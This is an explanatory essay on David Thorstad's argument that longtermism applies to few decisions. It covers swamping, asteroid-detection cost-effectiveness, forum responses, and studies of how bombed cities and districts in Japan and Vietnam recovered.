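# The scope of longtermism: when the far future should decide what we do

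## What longtermism claims and what could limit its scope

Longtermism is the thesis that in a large class of decisions the best option is the one that is best for the far future. "Far" here means more than about a century from now, and it can mean millions of years. Nick Beckstead defended a thesis of this kind in his 2013 doctoral dissertation, and the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later developed the version that most of the philosophical debate is about. They and others first had in mind a philanthropist deciding what to fund, with no prior attachment to any cause. Longtermists answer that she should fund whatever does most for the long-term future, for instance work that lowers the chance of human extinction.

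That answer leaves open the scope question, which is how many decisions longtermism is true of. It might be true of a foundation's choice between malaria nets and asteroid detection but not of a parent's choice of park for Sunday afternoon. If it is true of only a small class of decisions, longtermism is advice for a few people with unusual freedom over money or careers. If it is true of nearly all decisions, most people have the wrong reasons for most of what they do. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the scope is narrow. A first version circulated in 2021 as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and the Australasian Journal of Philosophy later accepted the paper.

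### The basic argument

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the plainest version of the argument in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They start with the number of people who might one day live. Nobody knows that number, so they use its expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In their example, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3.

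The same sum includes future people. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting to the end. Then the expected number of future people is at least 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. That is more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

Longtermism also relies on the moral premise that a benefit or harm counts the same whenever it happens. If you could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, with no other consequences, you should spare the two. You can accept this and still prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years, because people expect to be richer later and a pound will then do less for them, but that reason doesn't apply to pain.

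Most of the dispute is over the premise that people alive now can affect the far future in a direction they can foresee. One doubt is that the effects of an action fade, or become impossible to predict, long before the year 5000. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reply in *The case for strong longtermism* by appealing to persistent states, which are conditions of the world that, once they come about, can be expected to last extremely long. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Survival is another, though it is less secure. If the world could still settle into either state, and something we do now changes the odds between them, the effect of our action lasts as long as the state does.

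Given these premises, even tiny changes in the probability of extinction matter a great deal. If 10¹⁴ lives are to come, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much in expectation as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria as their benchmark for the best near-term use of money. Bednets save a life for about 4,000 dollars, or 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. They admit that more speculative near-term projects might do better, but doubt that the difference would be large enough to matter. Spending 100 dollars to prevent extinction therefore beats spending it on bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.025 divided by 10¹⁴, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. No experiment could detect a change that small, so every estimate of this kind rests on a model of how the money would reduce the risk.

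### How many future lives

The break-even point depends on how many lives the future is expected to contain. Thorstad reports published estimates from about 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about whether humanity will settle other planets and whether digital minds will exist and count morally. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry to show how much each assumption contributes.

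| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Very large scenarios dominate the expected number of future people, even when they are unlikely. If you become 50% confident that there will be no future people, the expected number only halves, but a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They recognize that readers may distrust an argument that relies on tiny credences in scenarios that sound like science fiction, so they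 repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

Raising the estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴ lives lowers the break-even point for 100 dollars from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶, and almost any intervention with a plausible rationale will then pass. A longtermist conclusion that holds at 10¹⁴ lives is much harder to dismiss than one that requires 10²⁴.

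### Better in prospect, better in fact, and required

"Best" has been ambiguous so far. An option's ex ante value is its value given the evidence available before choosing, which for the lottery ticket is £3. Its ex post value is the value it turns out to have, which for the ticket is either £300 or nothing. Longtermism is easier to believe as a claim about ex post value. Even a trip to the shops can change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born and who is alive in a thousand years, so trivial choices may well make vast differences. But nobody can foresee these differences, so they don't help anyone decide whether to go shopping. The debate is almost entirely about ex ante value, and so is Thorstad's paper.

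A second distinction is between axiological longtermism, a claim about which options are best, and deontic longtermism, which adds that we should take them. One can accept the first without the second by holding that we are not always required to do what is best. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks you to wade into a pond for her football. Her joy might outweigh your ruined clothes, but you may still refuse, whereas you would be obliged to go in if she were drowning.

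Longtermists argue that funding work against extinction resembles rescuing someone who is drowning. Thornley (2022), in *Paper summary*, sets out the premise that Greaves and MacAskill use to get from value to duty: when some actions have much better effects than all others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent, and violate no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them. If the best option's long-term advantage is only modest, the duty may no longer hold, even though the option is still best. Thorstad addresses only the axiological question of which options are best, but a narrow answer to it would also weaken the deontic claim about what we should do.

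### Swamping

An option can be best for the far future and best overall in two quite different ways, and Thorstad aims at only one of them. His notation is light. Let the value of an option $o$ be the sum of its short-term and long-term value, $V_o = S_o + L_o$. Write $\Delta$ for a change relative to some baseline, such as doing nothing, and $E$ for expected value. Let $O$ be the set of options. A *longtermist option* is one whose expected long-term benefit is near the highest available:

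$$E[\Delta L_o] \geq T \cdot \max_{o' \in O} E[\Delta L_{o'}]$$

Here $T$ is a threshold for "near-best", and Thorstad suggests 0.9. A *swamping option* is one whose expected long-term benefit exceeds the expected short-term effect of every available option, its own included:

$$E[\Delta L_o] > \max_{o' \in O} \left| E[\Delta S_{o'}] \right|$$

*Swamping longtermism* is then the claim, about a given decision, that the ex ante best option is a swamping option that is also near-best for the far future. (Thorstad's own name for it is swamping axiological strong longtermism, or swamping ASL.)

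Suppose a foundation can make one of two grants. The first is expected to save 50 lives in the short term and 5 in the long term. The second is expected to save 2 in the short term and 400 in the long term. Swamping longtermism is true of this decision because the second grant is best both overall, with 402 lives against 55, and for the far future, and its long-term effect of 400 exceeds the largest short-term effect of either grant, which is 50.

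Suppose instead that the first grant offers 50 in the short term and 20 in the long term, and the second offers 2 and 21. The first grant is best overall, with 70 against 23, and it is still near-best for the far future, since 20 is more than nine tenths of 21. But a foundation that ignored the far future would have made the same choice. According to Thorstad's convergence thesis, the option that does the most good soon will often do nearly the most good in the far future as well. The usual illustration is the economist Tyler Cowen's case for economic growth, although Thorstad notes that growth might turn out to be a swamping option as well.

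The second inequality uses absolute values, so it counts harms as well as benefits. Oddly, this means that a single extremely harmful choice among the available options makes swamping very hard to achieve. This doesn't affect Thorstad's case studies, because he compares only benefits in them.

Thorstad has good reasons to concentrate on swamping. The leading arguments try to establish it, and it is the version of longtermism that would change what people do. The inference to a duty also relies on it, as the pond cases suggest. Greaves and MacAskill would probably not object. They allow that their arguments leave open whether bednets might be the best thing for the far future too, but they think it unlikely, and they borrow another writer's phrase for such a coincidence, "surprising and suspicious convergence". Because Thorstad restricts himself to swamping, his conclusions don't cover convergent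 cases, and someone could accept everything he says and still believe that ordinary good works are also good for the distant future.

### How far longtermists say it reaches

Claims about longtermism's scope began with the philanthropist's decisions and have since been extended to others. Greaves and MacAskill themselves are fairly careful. In 2019 they spoke of a wide class of decision situations. By 2021 their thesis covered "the most important decision situations facing agents today", by which they mean a society or an individual deciding how to spend money with no restriction on the cause, and an individual choosing a career. They claim that in those situations every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. They say their thesis would stand even if this were true of no other decision. Their essay is now the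 first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), which Oxford University Press published in September 2025 and which Thorstad, the essay's chief critic on scope, co-edited.

Thorstad reads Beckstead as extending longtermism further, to decisions within global health, where long-run effects might supply most of the expected value even in a choice between two health programmes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on effective altruism, goes furthest. He would have people make even mundane decisions, such as what to talk about at the dinner table, with an eye to the long term. They would do this by pursuing proxy goals, which are nearer, more manageable aims that tend to go along with a better far future, so he does not expect them to estimate the effect of a conversation on the next million years. By contrast, Thorstad remarked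 in an early talk on his paper, many opponents of longtermism think it applies to few decisions or none.

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) distinguishes a minimal form of longtermism from an expansive one that covers most decisions. According to Greaves and Tarsney, the standard argument, even if granted in full, shows only that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should move significantly more resources towards reducing a few risks from technology. Most decisions are unlike these. A transport minister cannot give the bus budget to AI safety researchers, because her superiors or the courts would stop her, and someone choosing breakfast has no option that directly reduces such risks. Longtermism might still be true of these choices because of their indirect effects, but the standard argument does not show that it is. Greaves and Tarsney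 think the expansive view may be right, but that the case for it is much less robust.

The scope of longtermism depends a good deal on how large the long-term advantage is. If the best work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) does ten or a hundred times as much good as providing bednets, then your breakfast's indirect and heavily diluted effect on such work will matter less than the pleasure of eating it. If the factor is more like 10¹⁰, the diluted effect might matter more.

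Greaves and Tarsney run a similar calculation for a whole society that divides its income between consumption and reducing existential risk. They assume that each doubling of spending in either area buys the same further gain, and that the world now spends about a billion dollars a year on reducing the risks. If an extra dollar spent on risk reduction does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest, the best share of world income to spend on it is about 0.25%. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71%. They say that longtermists hold views at both ends of that range, and that the model provides no way to choose between them.

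### What to grant for the sake of argument

Many people reject longtermism for reasons that have little to do with scope. Some economists discount future welfare simply because it is future. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails at even a modest discount rate of this kind. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so it is no loss if future people never come to exist. A pessimist may think that humanity's survival would be bad on balance. Greaves and MacAskill reply to the last two objections that one can also try to improve a future that will contain a great many beings in any case, for example by influencing how advanced AI develops.

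These objections deserve discussion, but they would complicate a test of scope because they apply in the same way to every decision that depends on the premise they reject. It is simpler to grant the longtermist the following assumptions. Ex ante value is expected value, even when the probabilities are minute. Value at different times adds up, with no discount for lateness. Additional good lives make the world better, and the future will be good on the whole. The estimates of future population are usable, at least towards the lower end. Thorstad disputes this last assumption in other work, arguing that preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow soon after, but his case for a narrow scope does not depend on this objection.

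### Three factors that limit scope

Thorstad calls a feature of a decision scope-limiting if it makes swamping longtermism less likely to hold of that decision. He describes three.

*Rapid diminution* occurs when the probability of long-term effects falls so fast as their size grows that they add little expected value. An action might change the next million years, but the chance may be so small that multiplying it by the stakes still gives a small number.

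*Washing out* occurs when an action's possible good and bad long-term effects largely cancel in expectation, usually because the person choosing has too little evidence to tell whether the effects would be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill use the phrase more broadly, for any decay over time in an action's expected effects.

*Option unawareness* means that the agent has not thought of some of the options open to her. Some physically possible use of her money may have an enormous long-term payoff, but if she has never thought of it, it is hardly one of the options she is choosing between.

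None of this refutes longtermism. Thorstad says that swamping longtermism could be true of a decision even when all three factors are present, and that some decisions may largely lack them. But he thinks the factors are common, and concludes that a longtermist who applies the view to a particular decision must do more than point out that the future is very large. They must either show that the factors are largely absent or explain why the far future should decide the matter anyway.

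This seems a fair demand, but it matters much less for some claims than for others. Greaves and MacAskill need only one good option. For the factors to defeat their claim, every option open to a society would need to have a negligible expected effect on the far future, including paying for research into better options or investing the money until one turns up. It would also have to be nearly certain that no such option will ever appear. A person free to choose among causes therefore has many chances to find a swamping option, even if such options are rare. The transport minister has very few chances, so both sides could be right about different decisions.

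Thorstad has become more guarded about whether longtermism holds for a philanthropist choosing freely among causes today. In the early talk he said that its scope "probably contains" this case. In the later paper he calls the scope "restricted, if perhaps nonempty", and he doubts that much current work on existential risk escapes the three factors. Settling that requires numbers for particular options, and both sides consider the search for asteroids the option with the best evidence behind it.

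## Detecting asteroids

In the early 1990s, the US Congress decided to pay for a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. The money went to the Spaceguard Survey, a collection of projects that track near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to our planet. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that swamping longtermism may have been true of this decision. He uses it as the good case to contrast with less promising ones, so the arithmetic behind it matters, and his manuscript contains a mistake.

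NASA classes an asteroid more than a kilometre across as catastrophic. An impact of that size would alter the climate much as a nuclear winter would, and farming might collapse worldwide. It is less clear whether the impact could kill everyone. There is good evidence that the impact at the end of the Cretaceous killed every land vertebrate heavier than five kilograms, but, as Thorstad points out, a technological civilisation can adapt to a sudden change of climate better than dinosaurs could.

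### What the survey cost per life

Thorstad starts from a cost of 70 million dollars, for which astronomers mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Asteroids that large hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. He assumes that the survey can predict impacts only for the next hundred years, and that an undetected impact in that time would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. For the number of future lives he takes the lowest published estimate, 10¹³. The expected number of lives at stake is then

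(1/6,000) × (1/1,000,000) × 10¹³ ≈ 1,700,

and 70 million dollars divided by 1,700 is about 42,000 dollars a life.

In the manuscript, however, Thorstad puts the cost at about 7 dollars a life. His footnote lists the impact rate among the numbers he multiplied, but you get 7 dollars only if you leave it out. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹³ lives is an expected loss of ten million lives, and 70 million dollars divided by ten million is 7. This error makes the survey look 6,000 times as cost-effective as it is on his own inputs.

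Bednets save a life for about 4,000 dollars. At 7 dollars a life, the survey would be more cost-effective than bednets even on the smallest estimate of the future, but at 42,000 dollars it is a tenth as cost-effective. Spending 70 million dollars on bednets would save 17,500 lives. The survey lowers the chance of extinction by 1/6,000 of a millionth, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it matches bednets once the expected number of future lives reaches about 10¹⁴, which is the estimate without space settlement or digital minds.

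This still assumes that a warning would always save us. Thorstad remarks that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of preparing successfully would raise the cost only to 7,000 dollars a life. Restoring the impact rate as well raises it to 42 million dollars, and the survey then matches bednets only if there will be about 10¹⁷ future lives. If we expect 10²⁴ lives, the survey costs far less than a cent per life on any of these assumptions, but it no longer matches bednets on the most cautious estimate of the future.

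### The lives an impact would take at once

The calculation so far counts only future people. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) also counts the people an impact would kill directly. Asteroids between one and ten kilometres across have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a given century. NASA estimated in 1992 that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry takes to be about 1.9 billion people. He assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early detection would let us avert those deaths by deflecting the asteroid, or by building shelters and evacuating the worst-hit areas. Multiplying the three numbers gives an expected 19,000 lives saved.

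Newberry estimates that $600 million had been spent on detection up to about 2019. He divides this by the number of lives saved and gets roughly $31,600 a life. With Thorstad's figure of $70 million, the cost is about $3,700 a life, which is slightly less than saving a life with bednets, even without counting future generations.

The far future swamped everything else in Congress's decision only if the survey's long-term benefit also exceeded its own short-term benefit. On Thorstad's assumption about extinction, the expected loss from an impact is a millionth of all future lives, compared with 1.9 billion lives within the century. The long-term loss is larger only if the future holds more than about 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. The impact rate and the chance that a warning helps don't affect this threshold, because they multiply both losses equally. If the future holds fewer lives than that, Congress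 was mostly paying to protect people alive this century.

Thorstad suggests that Congress may have funded the survey precisely because of its long-term effects, but it could have justified the cost without them. Newberry notes that government programmes commonly value a statistical life at around 9 million dollars, so even 31,600 dollars per life saved is very cheap.

For extinction, Newberry looks only at asteroids ten kilometres or more across, which have about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting Earth in a given century. He assumes at least a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity, and again a 5% chance that detection would avert the harm. Detection would then reduce extinction risk by about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 3 billion, which is twice the reduction that Thorstad's inputs give. The closeness of the two results is little reason for confidence in either, because only the impact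 rates rest on a scientific record. Newberry describes his 5% as a placeholder, and treats the resulting cost-effectiveness as a tentative upper bound because scientists don't agree that even the largest asteroids threaten extinction. Greaves and MacAskill adopt both the 1% and the 5%, and call them "fairly conservative".

### Why the scope-limiting factors seem absent

Rapid diminution seems absent because the survey is meant to keep humanity in existence, and Thorstad agrees that this effect can last a very long time.

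Thorstad also thinks that washing out is much less of a worry here than elsewhere. Scientists have evidence from past impacts and understand what determines an impact's force, so they can build reasonable computer models of the damage. Astronomy is one of the few fields with a good record of forecasts over centuries. NASA scientists were willing to estimate the chance of a catastrophic impact, while experts in most fields decline to forecast rare events so far ahead. Predicting whether an action will make the world better is usually hard because the answer depends on so many things, such as health, education and population size. For a programme that prevents extinction, he thinks it is enough to ask whether it would be good for humanity to continue.

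Option unawareness isn't a problem here either, because Congress already knew of a feasible programme at a reasonable price. There may have been a better option that nobody had thought of, but the survey could still have been a swamping option. Thorstad has to assume that the survey's long-term effects were near-best among the programmes Congress could fund. He says that anyone who doubts this can rerun the argument with whichever programme was near-best.

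These reasons are good, though the forecasting record supports only part of the argument. Astronomers can work out where a tracked asteroid will be decades from now, but their record doesn't show whether governments would act on a warning in time or how many descendants the survivors would have.

### One good option for every donation

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad. Mathers posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good with their money and careers. A commenter, "trammell", replied that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted the argument about scope before Thorstad wrote it.

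The reply relies on scope being a class of decisions rather than of options. In any decision about where to give a dollar, one option is the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which work on asteroid risk. Suppose that giving there does more than twice as much long-term good as the best ordinary charity does in the short term. Then every decision about where to give a dollar is within scope, even if the effects of all the other options fade. Thorstad grants the case of Congress in the 1990s, but he doesn't discuss a donor who could pay for more monitoring today.

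Let $B$ be the most good that a dollar can do in the short term, and suppose that a dollar given to asteroid monitoring does $mB$ of good in the long term. The best option overall must do at least $mB$ of good, or monitoring would be better. At most $B$ of that can be short-term, so at least $(m-1)B$ is long-term. This is more than $B$ whenever $m$ is greater than 2, which is where the factor of two comes from.

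That makes the best option a swamping option. Thorstad's definition also requires it to be near-best for the far future, which takes a larger $m$. If no option does net harm in the short term, the best option overall can produce at most $B$ less long-term good than the best long-term option, since otherwise the long-term option would be better overall. Once $m$ reaches 10, this shortfall is at most a tenth of the most long-term good available, which is within the 0.9 threshold.

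Greaves and MacAskill supply the numbers needed to tell whether $m$ is that large. They use Newberry's estimate that 1.2 billion dollars would be enough to find nearly every remaining asteroid more than ten kilometres across. The chance of one hitting Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Using the same 1% and 5% as before, the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper puts the resulting reduction in extinction risk at 1 in 300 billion. The table shows how many lives each 100 dollars saves in expectation, for three estimates of the number of future lives. The last column is calculated from their inputs.

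| Use of 100 dollars | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey (71 million dollars in total) | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Further detection (1.2 billion dollars in total) | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bednets, short-term effect only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

On an estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, further detection does about eleven or twelve times as much good as bednets, so it passes both tests, the second narrowly. On the lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, it does roughly a thousandth as much good as bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their example fails. The commenter in Mathers's thread says the argument works "even on relatively low estimates" of the future's value, which is true of 10¹⁸ but not 10¹⁴.

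Newberry gives a much more favourable figure for further detection, about $1,800 a life, assuming humanity stays on Earth. But he treats the 1 in 150 million as the chance of an extinction-causing impact and omits the 1% and 5% factors he applied to past work. Including both raises the cost to about $3.6 million a life.

So the argument needs an expected future population of at least about 10¹⁷, and closer to 10¹⁸ to meet the whole definition. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a one-in-a-billion credence that biological humans will fill the Solar System is enough to reach 10¹⁸, and it is hard to insist that the chance is lower. But nearly all the value of the donation then comes from that possibility. Anyone who accepts expected value even for tiny probabilities has to accept the result. Thorstad mentions views on which small chances of preventing huge harms count for far less than their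 expected value, and on those views the donation could easily do less good than bednets.

The size of the donation matters less. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an individual philanthropist, Shivani, who might worry that $10,000 is too little to affect anything. They answer that her donation should do roughly its proportional share of the good. Organisations working on these risks accept small sums and would expand if they received more. Returns to scale are also more likely to fall than to rise, and if they fall, a small gift does more good per dollar than a large one.

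Thorstad can't use option unawareness to exclude the B612 Foundation from donors' choices, even though most donors have never heard of it. He sets aside "shallow" unawareness, the kind that a few hours of reading can cure, and donors who don't know about asteroid charities are unaware in this way.

### How much is left to find

By 2021 astronomers had tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across and, very probably, every one over ten kilometres. Newberry reports that this lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophic impact in the next century from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. For the largest asteroids, the estimate fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. The estimates fell because the asteroids they found turned out not to be heading for Earth. The survey was therefore valuable ex ante, as a way of finding out whether any asteroid needed deflecting,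 though it has not yet led anyone to prevent an impact.

This early success leaves less for today's donors to do. Newberry says that if current models of the asteroid population are right, astronomers have already found all the asteroids over a kilometre across. The remaining risk comes from the possibility that the models are wrong. Further money would mostly pay for testing the models and finding any asteroids the astronomers missed. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $100 on further detection reduces extinction risk by about 1/1,700 as much as spending $100 on the original survey did.

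Smaller asteroids can still surprise astronomers. In 2019 they spotted one about 100 metres across only the day before it passed Earth at a fifth of the Moon's distance. An object of that size could not end humanity, so the case for a better search for them has to rest mainly on near-term benefits. Comets are a more serious gap. Newberry thinks they plausibly pose about as much catastrophic risk as the remaining asteroids. But they spend little time near the Sun and are very hard to detect elsewhere, so finding them would probably cost much more.

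Another commenter in Mathers's thread, "David T", suggests that asteroid monitoring may already have all the money it needs to warn us of a catastrophe. He also suspects that a donation to a private organisation does less than a large government programme did. The first commenter accepts these as reasonable objections to the claim that monitoring does twice as much good as the best charity. He complains only that Thorstad's paper doesn't make them, which is true.

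Donors also cannot "always" give the next dollar to asteroid detection, since Newberry estimates that $1.2 billion would finish the search for large asteroids. Greaves and Tarsney stress that the standard longtermist argument concerns the value of extra money at present levels of spending, and leaves open how fast that value would fall if much more money came in. For asteroid detection, it would fall quickly. If donors took the argument seriously, they could fund the whole search, and their next decisions would then be within the scope of longtermism only if they had another option with a large long-term benefit. Until the search is fully funded, each donor can still give to it.

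### Deflection and other dangers

Some readers may worry that asteroid detection leads to research on deflection, and that deflection technology is more dangerous than the asteroids. A device that can push an asteroid off a collision course could in principle push another onto one. Thorstad mentions this worry, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, but doesn't pursue it. Newberry keeps his discussion of deflection short partly because he is wary of spreading hazardous information.

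The worry is hard to dismiss because further detection lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 300 billion. If it also raised the chance that someone destroys humanity with deflection technology by more than that, it would do more harm than good, and no record of past events could show whether the increase is that large. So washing out may be a problem even here. The evidence about asteroids is excellent, but whether further detection does more good than harm depends partly on what people would do with the technology, and the evidence about that is poor.

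Astronomers can search for asteroids without anyone building a deflector, and if they find nothing on a collision course, there is less reason to build one. Thorstad notes that a warning would also be useful without deflection, because governments could stockpile food and protect key infrastructure. These points make it more likely that detection does good on balance, though they don't establish it to within one part in 300 billion.

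High risk from other sources also weakens the case. In Mathers's thread, David T observes that many longtermists expect serious danger from AI within a few decades. If AI systems either destroy humanity or take over watching for asteroids in thirty years, a survey meant to protect us for a century will be useful for only thirty years. This alone removes about 70% of the benefit, since the chance of an impact is about the same in every decade. Other risks reduce the benefit even more by lowering the expected number of future lives.

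A third commenter in the thread, Karthik Tadepalli, asks why longtermists don't give their money to asteroid monitoring if the argument is sound. The reply is that almost all of them think something else is better, and that the asteroid example is deliberately cautious, meant for people who distrust the less certain estimates behind other work. Greaves and Tarsney likewise report that longtermists usually consider work on natural risks much less cost-effective than work on risks from technology, because natural risks are so much smaller. The reply fairly explains the purpose of the example, but further detection beats bednets only if the expected future population is at least a thousand times the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates. A donor who won't accept a figure that high needs a different option, and the alternatives longtermists prefer lack the record of evidence that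 made the asteroid example persuasive.

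## What lasted from bombing, slavery and the plough

If an asteroid wiped out humanity, the effect would last forever, but most decisions have nothing like that at stake. When people build a road, fund a clinic or fight a war, it is unclear how much of the effect remains a century later. Thorstad thinks very little usually does, which is why he expects rapid diminution in most decisions. His evidence comes from economists who have looked for traces of old events in modern data.

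### How fast the probabilities fall

Under rapid diminution, large long-term effects are too unlikely to add much expected value. Thorstad illustrates this with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. An effect above fifty lives is then more than five standard deviations from the centre and has a probability below one in a million. Together, all such effects add only about 0.000015 lives to the expected value. The model allows for an effect of a billion lives, but it is so unlikely that you could ignore it.

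This example mixes two of his factors, washing out and rapid diminution. Washing out occurs here because every possible benefit is matched by an equally likely harm, so a bell curve centred on zero has an expected value of zero however wide it is. Considering only the benefits shows what rapid diminution does by itself.

Suppose the benefit $k$ is at least one life and its probability density is proportional to $k^{-a}$. This is a power law, and its tail is much fatter than a bell curve's. The expected benefit is

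$$E[k]=\int_1^\infty k\,(a-1)\,k^{-a}\,dk=\frac{a-1}{a-2}\quad\text{for } a>2.$$

If $a$ is 2 or less, the integral is infinite. The number of future lives is presumably finite, so the table below stops at the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴.

| Exponent $a$ | Median benefit (lives) | Chance of more than 50 lives | Expected benefit (lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.04% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 32 |
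| 1.5 | 4 | 14% | 10 million |

The median benefit hardly changes from row to row, while the expected benefit rises from 2 lives to 10 million. When $a$ is 1.5, more than 99.9% of the expected benefit comes from effects larger than a million lives, and only one action in a thousand has such an effect. Someone who studied thirty of these actions would probably see no effect that large.

Thorstad argues for thin tails from persistence scepticism, the view that most actions make no large and lasting difference to the long-term future. He does not claim that the normal distribution is always the right model. If persistence scepticism is right, economists who search for lasting effects should have trouble finding them.

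### Bombed cities in Japan

Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War to test whether a temporary disaster permanently changes a city's size. Their data covered 303 cities, and the damage to each depended partly on luck. The second atomic bomb, for instance, fell on Nagasaki only because cloud hid Kokura, the bombers' first choice.

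They used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to estimate how far bombing had changed each city's share of the national population between 1940 and 1947. Then they estimated how much of that change the city had reversed by 1960. A coefficient of 0 would mean none of it, and −1 all of it. They found −1.05, with a standard error of 0.10. When they also allowed for each city's pre-war growth rate, the coefficient was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. So the typical city took less than twenty years to return to its pre-war path relative to other cities. Government reconstruction money explains little of this, since it accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96% growth in the worst-hit cities.

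Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth trends even though the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% and 8.5% of their people, on figures that Davis and Weinstein consider too low. This makes it less likely that bombed cities recovered only because evacuees went home, although deaths averaged just 1% of the population in cities where the raids killed anyone. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* found that Hiroshima's internal layout was back to its pre-war state within five years, although the bomb had destroyed the centre and spared the outskirts. In their follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically recovered even the specific industries it had before.

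In the 2002 paper, Davis and Weinstein also compared the population density of 39 Japanese regions over some 8,000 years. The rank correlation between density in 725 and density in 1998 is 0.71, so the regions that were crowded in the eighth century are mostly still the crowded ones. Davis and Weinstein think the best explanation is that some places have lasting advantages, such as a river, a coast or a plain. Bombing destroyed buildings but not those advantages, so people had the same reasons as before to live there.

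This suggests that an effect is likely to fade when the causes that produced the old situation are still at work. A longtermist can accept this and look for actions that change those causes, which may include institutions. Broadstreet's blog article *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports a 2004 study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm in which bombed West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, while East German cities did not. East and West Germany had very different institutions after the war, though one such comparison can't establish that institutions made the difference.

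### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Vietnam is a harder test than Japan because it was much poorer and the bombing was heavier. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, estimate that the American bombing of Indochina had about a hundred times the combined force of the two atomic bombs. About 70% of the bombs dropped on Vietnam hit a tenth of its 584 districts. In Quang Tri province, the bombers spared only 11 of 3,500 villages.

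Economic theory allows two outcomes. In the standard growth model, a region that loses buildings and machinery invests and grows faster until it is back where it would have been. In a poverty-trap model, the region becomes too poor to save and invest, so it stays poor. Miguel and Roland wanted to know which had happened. American commanders hadn't picked districts at random, so simply comparing heavily bombed districts with others could mislead. But the heaviest bombing was near the 17th parallel, where negotiators from outside Vietnam had drawn the border between North and South in 1954. So Miguel and Roland used a district's distance from that line to predict how much bombing it received, and related the predicted bombing to later poverty.

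“The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam” estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +3.5). The average poverty rate was 41%. Heavily bombed provinces may have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but consumption then grew faster there, and by 2002 no clear difference remained. A later corrigendum fixed an error that had placed districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. The correction changed the estimates only modestly and, according to the corrigendum, the main findings stand.

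Thorstad says the Japanese and Vietnamese findings hold half a century later, but the data in the 2002 study of Japanese city populations end in 1965, and the Vietnamese data end in 2002, less than thirty years after the bombing stopped. Neither study covers the far future in the longtermist's sense. This doesn't hurt his argument much, because if a difference between districts has disappeared after thirty years, there is little reason to expect it to return after a hundred.

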